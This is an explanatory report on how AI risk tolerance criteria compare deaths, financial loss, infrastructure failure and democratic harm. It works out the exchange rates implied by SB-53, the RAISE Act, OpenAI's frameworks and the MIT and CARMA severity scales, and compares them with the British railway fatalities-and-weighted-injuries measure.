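# Common metrics for comparing different kinds of AI harm in risk tolerance criteria

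## Why would a tolerance limit need to compare different kinds of harm?

A risk tolerance criterion sets how likely harm of a given severity may be before an activity becomes unacceptable. Regulators of dangerous industries have written such limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gathered these figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to work out how developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) could set their own limits. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's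 *AI Act Documents*) commit to keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable, so they must decide what "acceptable" means.

Most criteria of this kind require the chance of harm at least as bad as S to stay below p per year. For example, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. Here S is 50 deaths in a single event and p is 0.0002. HSE later estimated the risk for about 1,400 major-hazard sites in Britain and found roughly 50 over the limit.

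Choosing p is hard, but p is at least always in the same unit, and arithmetic can convert a probability for one period into a probability for another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how to pace AI development, expresses the danger of catastrophe as a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent.

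Limits on the same kind of harm are just as easy to combine. US rocket launches once had to meet three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. According to Koessler and colleagues, the industry then switched to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the old sum of 90 in a million. The limits were simple to merge because all three were expressed in casualties.

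S is the difficult part. If every accident in scope kills people, counting the deaths is enough to tell whether an event is at least as bad as 50 deaths. But AI systems can cause several kinds of harm, and it is not obvious whether a cyberattack that kills nobody and costs $40 billion is better or worse than 50 deaths. Companies tend to handle this by joining separate thresholds with "or". OpenAI's safety framework counts harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scorecard of such documents, gave this no marks as a fully quantitative tolerance, mainly because the framework attaches no numerical probabilities (p) to specific risks. The "or" deserves as much attention, because it reflects a judgment that thousands of casualties and hundreds of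 billions of dollars in damage are similarly severe.

The harms fall into five kinds. Deaths are the most familiar, for instance from a biological weapon that a terrorist group built with a model's advice. Economic damage covers fraud, theft, ransomware and destroyed property. Loss of critical infrastructure means that power, water, payments or communications fail over a wide area. It overlaps with the first two kinds, since a long blackout also kills people and costs money. Erosion of democratic institutions ranges from a subverted election to a slow decline of public trust. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats irreversible loss of control as the catastrophe to avoid. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, says that the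 severity of total human disempowerment would appear infinite in a standard risk assessment.

A single S for all five kinds of harm requires a common metric, meaning one unit or scale on which people can compare or add harms of different kinds. Such a metric sets exchange rates, which are the amounts of one harm treated as equal to one unit of another, such as dollars per death.

### Ranking, adding and testing

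People use a common metric to rank risks, add them up, and test the total against a limit. Each use places different requirements on the metric.

Ranking means deciding which of two risks is worse, usually to decide where to spend effort. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main advantages of stating, say, cyber risks and weapons risks in the same units. A company can then hold both to the same level, instead of spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger danger. They concede that estimates in shared units would make this possible even without a limit, which is a good reason to treat ranking separately from testing.

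Adding means combining several risks from one system into a total. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the expected harm per success. They subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance, then sum over the routes. Using their own illustrative inputs, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, would cause about $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. For biological attacks they prefer to count casualties, because converting them to dollars would introduce a "contestable conversion parameter". That choice is sensible within biology, but nobody can then add the biological and cyber figures into one total for the model without restoring that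 parameter.

Testing a system means comparing its total harm with a limit, so both must measure the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues compare their $67.9 billion total with the $1 billion figure in SB-53, California's law on frontier AI. The law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total, and about $49.7 billion of it comes from phishing, business email fraud and commodity malware, where each event is small. They acknowledge this difference and use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. A system can exceed a limit on total yearly harm without ever causing a single event as severe as S. It can also stay within that limit while risking an event that severe, because a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster adds only $100 million to expected yearly harm.

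Developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how to combine these separate judgments into an overall one as an unsolved problem. AI harms range from economic loss to violations of rights, some are harder to measure than others, and it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Risk managers in other fields have methods for combining risks, such as a weighted sum. Another method, called "globally at least equivalent", allows a new danger if reductions in other dangers are at least as large. Both methods require someone to specify how much of one harm offsets a given amount of another.

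### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The type of scale a metric uses determines which of these purposes it can serve. An ordinal scale, such as "minor", "severe" and "catastrophic", only ranks harms by severity, and assigning numbers to the labels doesn't change this. A cardinal scale, such as deaths or dollars, also shows how much worse one harm is than another, which is necessary for adding and averaging.

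When people average severity levels, the ranking of risks can depend on which numbers label the levels. In a hypothetical example, five levels are numbered 1 to 5. Risk X, if it materialises, always does level 4 harm, while risk Y has an even chance of doing level 2 or level 5 harm. X averages 4 and Y averages 3.5, so X looks worse. If the levels are relabelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order stays the same, but X averages 1,000 and Y averages 5,005, so Y looks worse. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either set of labels, so it can't settle which risk is worse.

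*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI risks using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning. For each risk they knew about, the 272 experts divided 100 points among five severity levels. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive racing between developers tie, with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but that tie holds only if every step on the scale is the same size. The study's other main measure, the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, does not depend on the size of the steps. On that measure the two risks differ somewhat, at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for racing, with overlapping confidence intervals.

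The second measure has the same form as a tolerance criterion, which favours ordinal scales. To test whether the chance of harm at least as bad as S stays below p, an assessor only needs to know which outcomes are at least as severe as S. An ordinal scale is enough for this if it covers all the kinds of harm in scope. It can also rank two risks when one is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of severity. It cannot rank X and Y above, because each is more likely than the other to reach some level. Nor does it allow harms to be added, because it does not fix how many minor harms amount to a severe one, so testing a total requires a cardinal scale.

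In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for staying with ordinal data because reviewers often give the same AI incident different severity scores. Their ranking of types of harm held steady when they varied the severity order and added noise to the annotations, which is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which harms to look at first. But on ranked data, their measure is a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks, so it still treats every step between ranks as equal.

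Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score on a cardinal scale can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains.

### Two systems compared

Suppose that a regulator has to compare two AI systems, both invented, with the following risks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $200 million |
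| Yearly chance of a subverted national election | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

On deaths alone, A is four times as bad as B, but adding the dollar losses reverses the order. At an exchange rate of $10 million per death, A's deaths count for $20 million and its total is $70 million. B's deaths count for $5 million and its total is $205 million, so B is worse by $135 million. People could disagree considerably about the rate and still rank B as worse, because A is worse only if a death counts for more than $100 million.

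These costs do not yet include the election risk. Let V be the dollar value of avoiding one subverted national election. The election risk adds 0.001V to A's expected cost and 0.0001V to B's, which narrows the gap by 0.0009V. A is worse overall only if 0.0009V exceeds $135 million, which requires V to exceed $150 billion. At $10 million per death, that threshold is equivalent to 15,000 deaths. Even if the regulator never writes down a value for V, deciding which system is worse implies a judgment about whether V is above or below $150 billion, given the other figures and assuming expected cost is the right measure.

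A limit changes which values of V matter. If the regulator tolerates an expected cost of up to $100 million a year, B fails whatever an election is worth. A's expected cost is $70 million plus 0.001V, so A fails only if V exceeds $30 billion. At a V of $50 billion both systems fail, though B still ranks as the worse of the two. A regulator who needs only a pass or a fail for A therefore has to decide whether V is above or below $30 billion, not whether it is above or below $150 billion.

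### The proposed metrics and their alternative

The proposed metrics fall into four families. Fatality equivalents count each injury as a fixed fraction of a death. Measures of healthy life, such as the disability-adjusted life year, count the healthy years that people lose to early death, illness and injury. Monetary measures assign a price to every harm, and for deaths they usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Multi-attribute severity classes define each level, such as "severe", with a separate description for each kind of harm, so a number of deaths and a breakdown of institutions can be placed at the same level without being converted to a common unit.

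The alternative is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm. A regulator might cap the chance of a subverted national election at 1 in 5,000 per year. System A would fail and System B would pass, and nobody would have to assign a value to an election. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies might begin with limits on harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths, as long as they do not neglect other harms. They also point out that a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. Anyone who sets five limits instead of one still has to decide how to divide the tolerable risk among them.

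## What do current AI severity scales treat as equally bad?

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have placed amounts of different harms at the same severity level, usually without discussing how much of one should equal how much of another. Dividing the dollar figure at a given level by the number of deaths gives the exchange rate that the scale implies. In AI laws, company policies and severity tables from 2025 and 2026, that rate ranges from $10,000 to roughly $100 million per death.

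### Thresholds joined by "or"

California's SB-53 sets a threshold for catastrophic risk that other lawmakers and companies have since copied. The statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death, somewhat above the official US values of a statistical life. The statute counts a serious injury the same as a death, so the rate is also $20 million per serious injury. An incident that puts 51 people in hospital and kills nobody can meet the threshold. The statute doesn't define "serious injury", which leaves developers to decide how bad an injury has to be.

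Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of company shares does not. The model must also have caused the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A blackout or a subverted election therefore counts only for the people it hurts and the property it destroys, and only if the model caused it in one of those ways.

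When a California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft, the threshold was more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the number of people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied rate to $20 million. They probably wanted a more sensitive trigger for casualties and had no view about the dollar value of a life. The $1 billion figure may now stay unchanged for a long time. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. If the figure does stay at $1 billion, inflation will reduce the real value of the implied rate.

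The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same wording as California's law, including the 50 people, the $1 billion, the single incident and the exclusion of share prices. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As of December 2026, California's threshold is in force but New York's is not yet.

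Restatements of SB-53's threshold tend to omit serious injuries. Brookings' explainer *What is California's AI safety law* gives the test as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's duties under the California law and the EU code of practice, likewise refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage and losses. OpenAI presents these figures as examples of severe harm, so it could still treat 51 serious injuries as severe. But anyone who relies on the company's figures alone would miss such an incident, which the statute covers.

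OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 document on how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, sets a second, much higher threshold. Severe harm starts at the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars mentioned earlier, and grave injuries count the same as deaths. The wording is loose, but the smallest round numbers that fit it, 1,000 people and $100 billion, give $100 million per death, five times California's rate. Reading "thousands" as nearly 10,000 lowers the figure to about $10 million, while instead reading "hundreds of billions" as nearly a trillion raises it to about $1 billion. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

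The higher threshold may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when it classed Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

An "or" between two harms means that either is enough to trigger the same duties, but the harms need not be equally bad. The thresholds therefore don't imply that California's legislators value a life at $20 million or that OpenAI values one at $100 million. A legislature might choose $1 billion because smaller cyber losses are too common to plan for one by one, and 50 people because the public expects a plan for anything deadlier. Both choices could be sensible even if the same legislators would spend far more than $1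 billion to prevent 51 deaths.

SB-53 doesn't add deaths and property damage together when it applies its thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Suppose one attack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property, and another kills nobody and destroys $1.1 billion. Only the second qualifies, because the first reaches 80 percent of one threshold and 90 percent of the other. If legislators held 50 deaths equal to $1 billion, they would count the first attack as $1.7 billion of harm and rank it well above the second.

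The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough to qualify, and the list includes infrastructure and rights, which the American thresholds cover only indirectly. The definition sets no exchange rate between deaths and dollars because it doesn't put a figure on "serious" harm to property, so whoever applies it has to decide case by case how much damage is serious.

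Lists without amounts suit reporting, where a false alarm does little harm. California's SB-53 also takes this approach, requiring developers to report any loss of control that causes a death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. A tolerance criterion needs amounts to set a useful S. When hundreds of millions of people use a model, at least one death or serious property loss in a year may be close to certain, so a limit on the chance of one would forbid either every such model or none.

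### The ten columns of the MIT study

Saeri and colleagues specified amounts for the five severity levels in their June 2026 Delphi study. Most of the core team work at MIT FutureTech, which researches the economics and technology of computing. The study had 272 experts rate 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, who distributed 100 points across the severity levels twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

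If nothing changes, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stay above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12 percent each); and inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation (11 percent each). Even then, all 24 remain at 5 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues say many risk governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Because this applies a tolerance criterion to their results, the judgment depends heavily on what "catastrophic" covers.

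The table that defines the levels has ten columns. Five cover material harm to people, infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five cover toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy. The four upper levels in three of the columns are enough to work out the main exchange rates between types of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Implied dollars per death |
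|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | None |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions | About $1 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | $10,000 at the top |
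| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | $100,000 at the floor |

At level 3, the death and dollar ranges rise in proportion, from one death and $1 million to 99 deaths and $100 million, so the rate is about $1 million per death throughout. Level 4 starts at about the same rate, with 100 deaths and $100 million. Deaths then rise by a factor of 10,000 but dollars by a factor of only 100, so the rate falls to $10,000 per death at the top of the level, where the scale equates a million deaths with $10 billion. At the bottom of level 5, the rate is back up to $100,000 per death.

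It is hard to think of a principle that would explain these changes in the rate. Scale aversion means giving a harm more weight when it happens in one large event. It would raise the dollars per death in large disasters if it applied to deaths, and lower them if it applied to money, perhaps on the grounds that enormous losses bring down whole economies. Neither version would make the rate fall a hundredfold and then jump tenfold at the border between two levels.

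The jump comes from a revision to the table. In the first version, catastrophic loss (level 5) began at $10 billion. Experts in pilot tests found this too low because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion. This multiplied the dollars per death at the bottom of level 5 by ten, although the reasons for the change had nothing to do with deaths. They acknowledge that it also left a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion would fall. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to one capable model would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. That falls in the gap if the table's amounts are for a single year, but over their study's five-year horizon the losses total about $340 billion, which is catastrophic.

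The table treats injuries very differently from California's SB-53. It puts severe injuries without loss of life at level 2, however many people suffer them. Read literally, it ranks a poisoning that maims 10,000 people and kills none at the same level as a financial loss of at most $1 million. Under SB-53, the number of people injured would be about 200 times the threshold for catastrophe, provided that a model had caused the poisoning in one of the ways the law lists.

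The columns for less tangible harms also imply exchange rates. Election interference is also at level 2, alongside losses of no more than $1 million. At the top of level 3, a privacy breach that exposes a million people is rated as severe as 99 deaths, or about 10,000 exposed people per death. An authoritarian takeover shares level 4 with a loss of $100 million, which a single large ransomware case could cause. Few people would accept these equivalences if they considered them one at a time, and probably nobody intended them. They arise because each column has to be divided into the same five levels.

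Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than 1 million. If that is right, the scale matches its most severe democratic harm to a death toll 100 times too low. They add that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money, and that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10 percent line. They think fixing the scale properly would require a separate Delphi study devoted to it.

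This affects the headline result more than the ranking. Each expert gave one set of points per risk, covering all ten columns. An expert who expected AI-driven unemployment to cost $100 billion and an expert who expected an AI-designed weapon to kill a million people would both have put their points at level 5. A hundred billion dollars is around a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so many of the 18 risks would probably reach catastrophe more easily through the money column, though we can't tell from the data how many. Saeri and colleagues contrast their figures with those from forecasting tournaments, which used stricter definitions of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Some of the gap arises because AI specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than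 practised forecasters do, but much of it must come from the different definitions of catastrophe.

ASeverity scale barely measures a harm that has no column of its own. The 24 risks included harm to AI systems themselves, in case they turn out to be sentient. Experts were instructed to rate this risk using the column on human and civil rights, adjusting it where appropriate. They found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main figures and cautioned that its low scores do not mean it is unimportant.

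### The CARMA levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), presents a severity scale for people assessing a particular AI system. Its framework adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. An assessor traces the steps by which a feature of the system could lead to harm in society, then chooses a likelihood band and a severity band. A workbook combines these choices into a report card with aggregate risk estimates. The bands are deliberately coarse, on the order of factors of ten, because rare AI accidents have too little history to support finer ones.

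The anchors for most of CARMA's harm severity levels imply $10 million per death, which is half of California's rate and ten times the MIT table's rate at level 3. The anchors for levels 4 and 6 imply only about $1 million per death. A purely financial loss therefore reaches level 4 at a tenth of the amount that the $10 million rate would require. Where a band spans a factor of ten, this is a difference of one whole band, and it affects any total that combines financial and fatal risks.

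The rate drops at level 4, recovers at level 5 and drops again at level 6. This seems more likely to come from rounding each anchor to a convenient power of ten than from a deliberate choice. A scale can have a good reason to let the rate fall as harms grow, since a very large loss may do more damage per dollar by causing firms and public services to fail, but that would produce a steady decline. An assessor can guard against the effect by converting deaths to dollars at one fixed rate and checking whether the level changes.

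### What the highest column hides

When a table has several columns, its users need a rule for events that score differently in each. A common rule is to give the event the highest level it reaches in any column. The "or" in SB-53 works the same way, but for one threshold instead of several.

Applied to the MIT table, the rule can contradict the table's own exchange rates. An event that kills 90 people, causes $90 million in damage, exposes the personal data of 900,000 people and leaves hospitals unable to function scores 3, because each of these harms is at level 3. An event that causes $101 million in damage and hurts nobody scores 4. Yet at the level 3 rate of $1 million per death, the deaths and financial damage in the first event alone are equivalent to a loss of $180 million.

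Harms in different columns don't add up because the rule counts only the worst column. Repeated events don't add up either. A hundred frauds of $50 million each count as a hundred level 3 events, though together they cost $5 billion, well inside level 4. The final score also doesn't show which kind of harm produced it. An authoritarian takeover and a large bankruptcy both score 4, although a regulator would respond to them with entirely different measures.

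One solid advantage of the rule is that it never counts the same harm twice. The ten columns overlap a great deal. A destroyed power station is infrastructure damage, property damage and financial loss, so adding up the columns would count it three times. Some national risk assessments add weighted scores despite this problem. For most purposes, a simpler remedy is to publish the level in every column alongside the highest one, so that readers can see both what determined the score and how much other harm came with it.

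### Averages and risk matrices

Averaging the level numbers also causes trouble, because it assumes equal steps between levels, and the steps in the MIT table are far from equal. Saeri and colleagues found that pragmatic efforts lowered the mean severity of a risk by 0.36 to 0.53, with a median of 0.44. Suppose the loss at each level is the minimum in the financial column, and zero at level 1. Moving 44 of the 100 points from level 4 to level 3 lowers the mean by 0.44 and the expected loss by about $44 million. Moving 11 points from level 5 to level 1 lowers the mean by the same amount but the expected loss by $11 billion, 250 times as much. The study's figures for the chance of catastrophe are therefore the better guide to what the efforts would achieve.

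Similar trouble arises when assessors combine severity levels with likelihood levels. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than a tenth. It can give the same rating to risks of vastly different size, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. If likelier hazards tend to be milder, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random choices.

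A risk matrix that uses the severe level of the MIT table can rate one risk as equal to or worse than another that has far more expected deaths. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood into "below 10 percent" and "10 percent or more". One risk has a 9 percent chance of killing 900,000 people, and another has an 11 percent chance of killing 200. Both belong in the severe row, but the second is in the likelier column, so any matrix that gives more weight to likelier harms rates it as equal or worse. The first risk has 81,000 expected deaths, and the second has 22.

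AI risks plausibly have the pattern that Cox found most dangerous, since fraud is frequent and mostly modest in scale, while engineered pandemics are improbable and immense. The width of the bands determines how badly a matrix can misrank such risks. If every likelihood and severity band covers a factor of ten, and the matrix ranks risks by adding the two level numbers, a risk with a higher total can still be the smaller one, but by less than a factor of ten, which is tolerable for a first screening. Level 4 of the MIT table covers a factor of 10,000 in deaths, so that limit does not apply to it. However, Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to spread points over the levels rather than choose a single cell, which preserves much of the information that a matrix discards.

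Cox's argument that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher depends on measuring risk as probability multiplied by severity. This is a fair test when severity is counted in deaths or dollars. But the severity of an authoritarian takeover may have no numerical value, and then it is unclear what it would mean for a matrix to misrank a takeover against a bankruptcy. Someone who believes that the severities of different kinds of harm can only be put in order can accept Cox's mathematics and still want a ranking.

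*AI Harmonics*, by Vei and colleagues, attempts to supply a common metric for different kinds of AI harm. It orders severity levels without assigning them dollars, deaths or other amounts, and it ranks political and physical harms as the most pressing. That ranking barely changes when the severity order changes, which answers the worry that the results depend entirely on how the levels are anchored.

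The measure in *AI Harmonics* still treats every step between severity levels as equal, so it does less to solve the problem with averages than it may appear to. It can look purely ordinal because it is built only from cumulative shares (the share of incidents at level 1, the share at level 2 or below, and so on). On a five-level scale, though, those shares always add up to 6 minus the average level. If every incident is at level 5, for example, the shares are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 1, or 6 minus 5. Summing the shares is therefore another way of averaging ranks. A ranking that used only the order of the levels would have to rely on something like the share of incidents above a chosen level, and that ranking could change depending on the level chosen.

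## How do safety-critical industries count injuries as fractions of a death?

Railways and road-safety agencies use fatality equivalents, which count an injury as a fraction of a death. These can be added up, so they provide a cardinal scale for physical harm. This approach falls between California's SB-53, which counts a serious injury the same as a death, and the severity table in the MIT study, which ranks any number of severe injuries below a single death.

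### The British railway weights

Britain's railways use a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, defines the weights. Under its older weights, one death equalled 10 major injuries, 200 class 1 minor injuries or 1,000 class 2 minor injuries. Major injuries included most fractures, loss of sight and any injury that kept a person in hospital for more than 24 hours. A minor injury was class 1 if it sent a passenger to hospital straight from the scene or left a worker unfit for normal duties for more than three days. The weights also covered shock without physical injury, with one death equal to 200 cases caused by a train accident or by witnessing a death, or 1,000 cases caused by lesser events such as verbal assaults.

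The weights changed on 21 January 2021. The main reason, according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), was to match the injury categories in the 2013 version of RIDDOR, the British regulations on reporting work-related accidents. One death now equals any of the following:

- 8 "specified" injuries to workers, such as fractures, amputations and serious burns
- 40 injuries that send a passenger or member of the public from the scene to hospital
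- 100 other injuries, or cases of shock, that keep a worker off normal duties for more than seven days
- 1,000 injuries or cases of shock of any other kind

The change matters most for passengers. A passenger's broken leg used to count as a tenth of a death but now counts as a fortieth, the same as a cut that needs a few stitches, as long as both people go to hospital from the scene. If a passenger with a broken wrist goes home and sees a doctor the next day, the injury now counts as a thousandth of a death instead of a tenth. The new rule is probably easier to apply, since station staff can see who leaves in an ambulance but may never learn the diagnosis.

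### One accident under both sets of weights

Suppose that a train derails with the casualties below, all of them invented.

| Casualties | Old weight | New weight | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passenger killed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 passengers with broken limbs, to hospital from the scene | 1/10 | 1/40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 60 passengers with cuts, to hospital from the scene, home the same day | 1/200 | 1/40 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
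| 100 passengers with bruises, no hospital visit | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 uninjured passengers in shock | 1/200 | 1/1,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 workers with broken limbs | 1/10 | 1/8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 workers off duty for two weeks with sprains | 1/200 | 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Total FWI** | | | **4.12** | **3.49** |

The total falls by only 15 percent, to 3.49, because two large changes nearly cancel out. The new weights subtract 1.5 for the passengers' broken limbs and add 1.2 for their cuts. The change would be much bigger with a different mix of injuries. If all 80 passengers who went to hospital had only cuts, the new weights would raise the total by 57 percent, from 2.22 to 3.49. If all 80 had broken limbs, the new weights would reduce it by 64 percent, from 9.82 to 3.49.

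One fortieth is still a reasonable average. RSSB's *Annual Safety Performance Report 2010/11* (2011) recorded 240 major injuries to passengers in the year to March 2011, and 1,201 minor ones that sent them to hospital. These total 30 FWI at the old weights, and 36 at the new weights if everyone with a major injury also went to hospital from the scene. The two sets of weights therefore give similar totals over a year of ordinary accidents, but they can differ almost threefold for a single unusual accident.

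A limit written in FWI therefore depends on which version of the weights is used. If a regulator had capped the harm from one accident at 4 FWI, the derailment would have exceeded the cap under the old weights but not under the new ones. According to Chenneour-Adams in *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions*, the industry's accident database provides both scores for each casualty, and the original fields still use the old definitions so that existing reports keep working.

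### Where the weights come from

Early British estimates relied on compensation and lost earnings. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) traces them to a 1946 study of road accidents based mainly on court awards. A 1956 study counted only lost output, physical damage, and medical and administrative costs, which made a serious injury worth 26 percent of a death. By 1970 the figure had fallen to 7 percent, mostly because economists had changed how they valued deaths. The estimated cost of a serious injury had roughly doubled in cash terms, but the cost of a death had risen eightfold, partly because economists had added an allowance for grief and stopped subtracting what the victim would have consumed.

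Surveys replaced this approach in the 1990s. In 1991 interviewers put a question known as a standard gamble to about 400 people in Britain. The respondent imagines having a certain injury and can choose a treatment that either cures it at once or kills the patient. The interviewer looks for the risk of death, p, at which the respondent can't decide whether to take the treatment. If full health has a value of 1, death 0 and life with the injury 1 − w, the two options are equal when 1 − w = 1 − p. The injury's weight w is therefore p, and someone who would accept at most a 5 percent risk of death to be cured treats the injury as a twentieth of a death.

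On average, the respondents put an injury with full recovery within a few months at 0.02 of a death, and the worst injury in the gamble questions at 0.233. The researchers weighted each kind of serious road injury by how often it occurs and got an average of 0.095 of a death, close to the 0.1 that the railways used for major injuries.

A similar number of people answered questions about money instead, with far less plausible results. On average, they valued the mildest injury at £0.76 million and a death at £4.25 million, so preventing six injuries that heal within months would be worth more than saving a life. Among those who ranked death as worse than an injury with some permanent disability, 26 percent would have paid the same to reduce either risk. The government dropped the money answers and used only the answers to the gamble questions.

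The gambles give less reliable weights, in relative terms, for milder injuries than for severe ones. For an injury with a slower but complete recovery, 75 percent of respondents refused any treatment that carried a risk of death. Taken literally, their answers give the injury a weight of zero, though they surely didn't think it was harmless. The average weight of 0.055 comes entirely from the minority who would accept some risk.

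From 2007 to 2008, the railways looked for a firmer basis for their injury weights in a research project called T440, the subject of RSSB's *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries*. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the project combined the relative values from the 1991 road survey with the mix of injuries that rail accidents cause. It found no persuasive reason to change the weight of major injuries, which counted as a tenth of a death. But it found a strong case for counting shock explicitly and for lowering the weight of minor injuries, which had all counted as 1/200 of a death.

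Minor injuries on the railway needed a lower weight because rail accidents cause much less whiplash than road accidents. British road statistics class whiplash as "slight", although most people in a pilot survey considered it as bad as a serious injury. Avoiding cuts and bruises alone was worth little more than £100 to respondents, but with whiplash included the government set the value of avoiding a slight injury at £6,080. A weight based on road injuries therefore overstates the harm of minor rail injuries. The same error can occur whenever one industry uses another's weight for a category with the same name.

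A separate internet survey in 2007 tried and failed to measure the value of avoiding rail injuries directly. Of 1,098 people who compared two injuries, 240 gave answers implying that an injury that healed within a week without a hospital visit was worse than one that involved a night in hospital and up to two weeks of recovery. RSSB still revised its weights in 2008, along the lines T440 had suggested.

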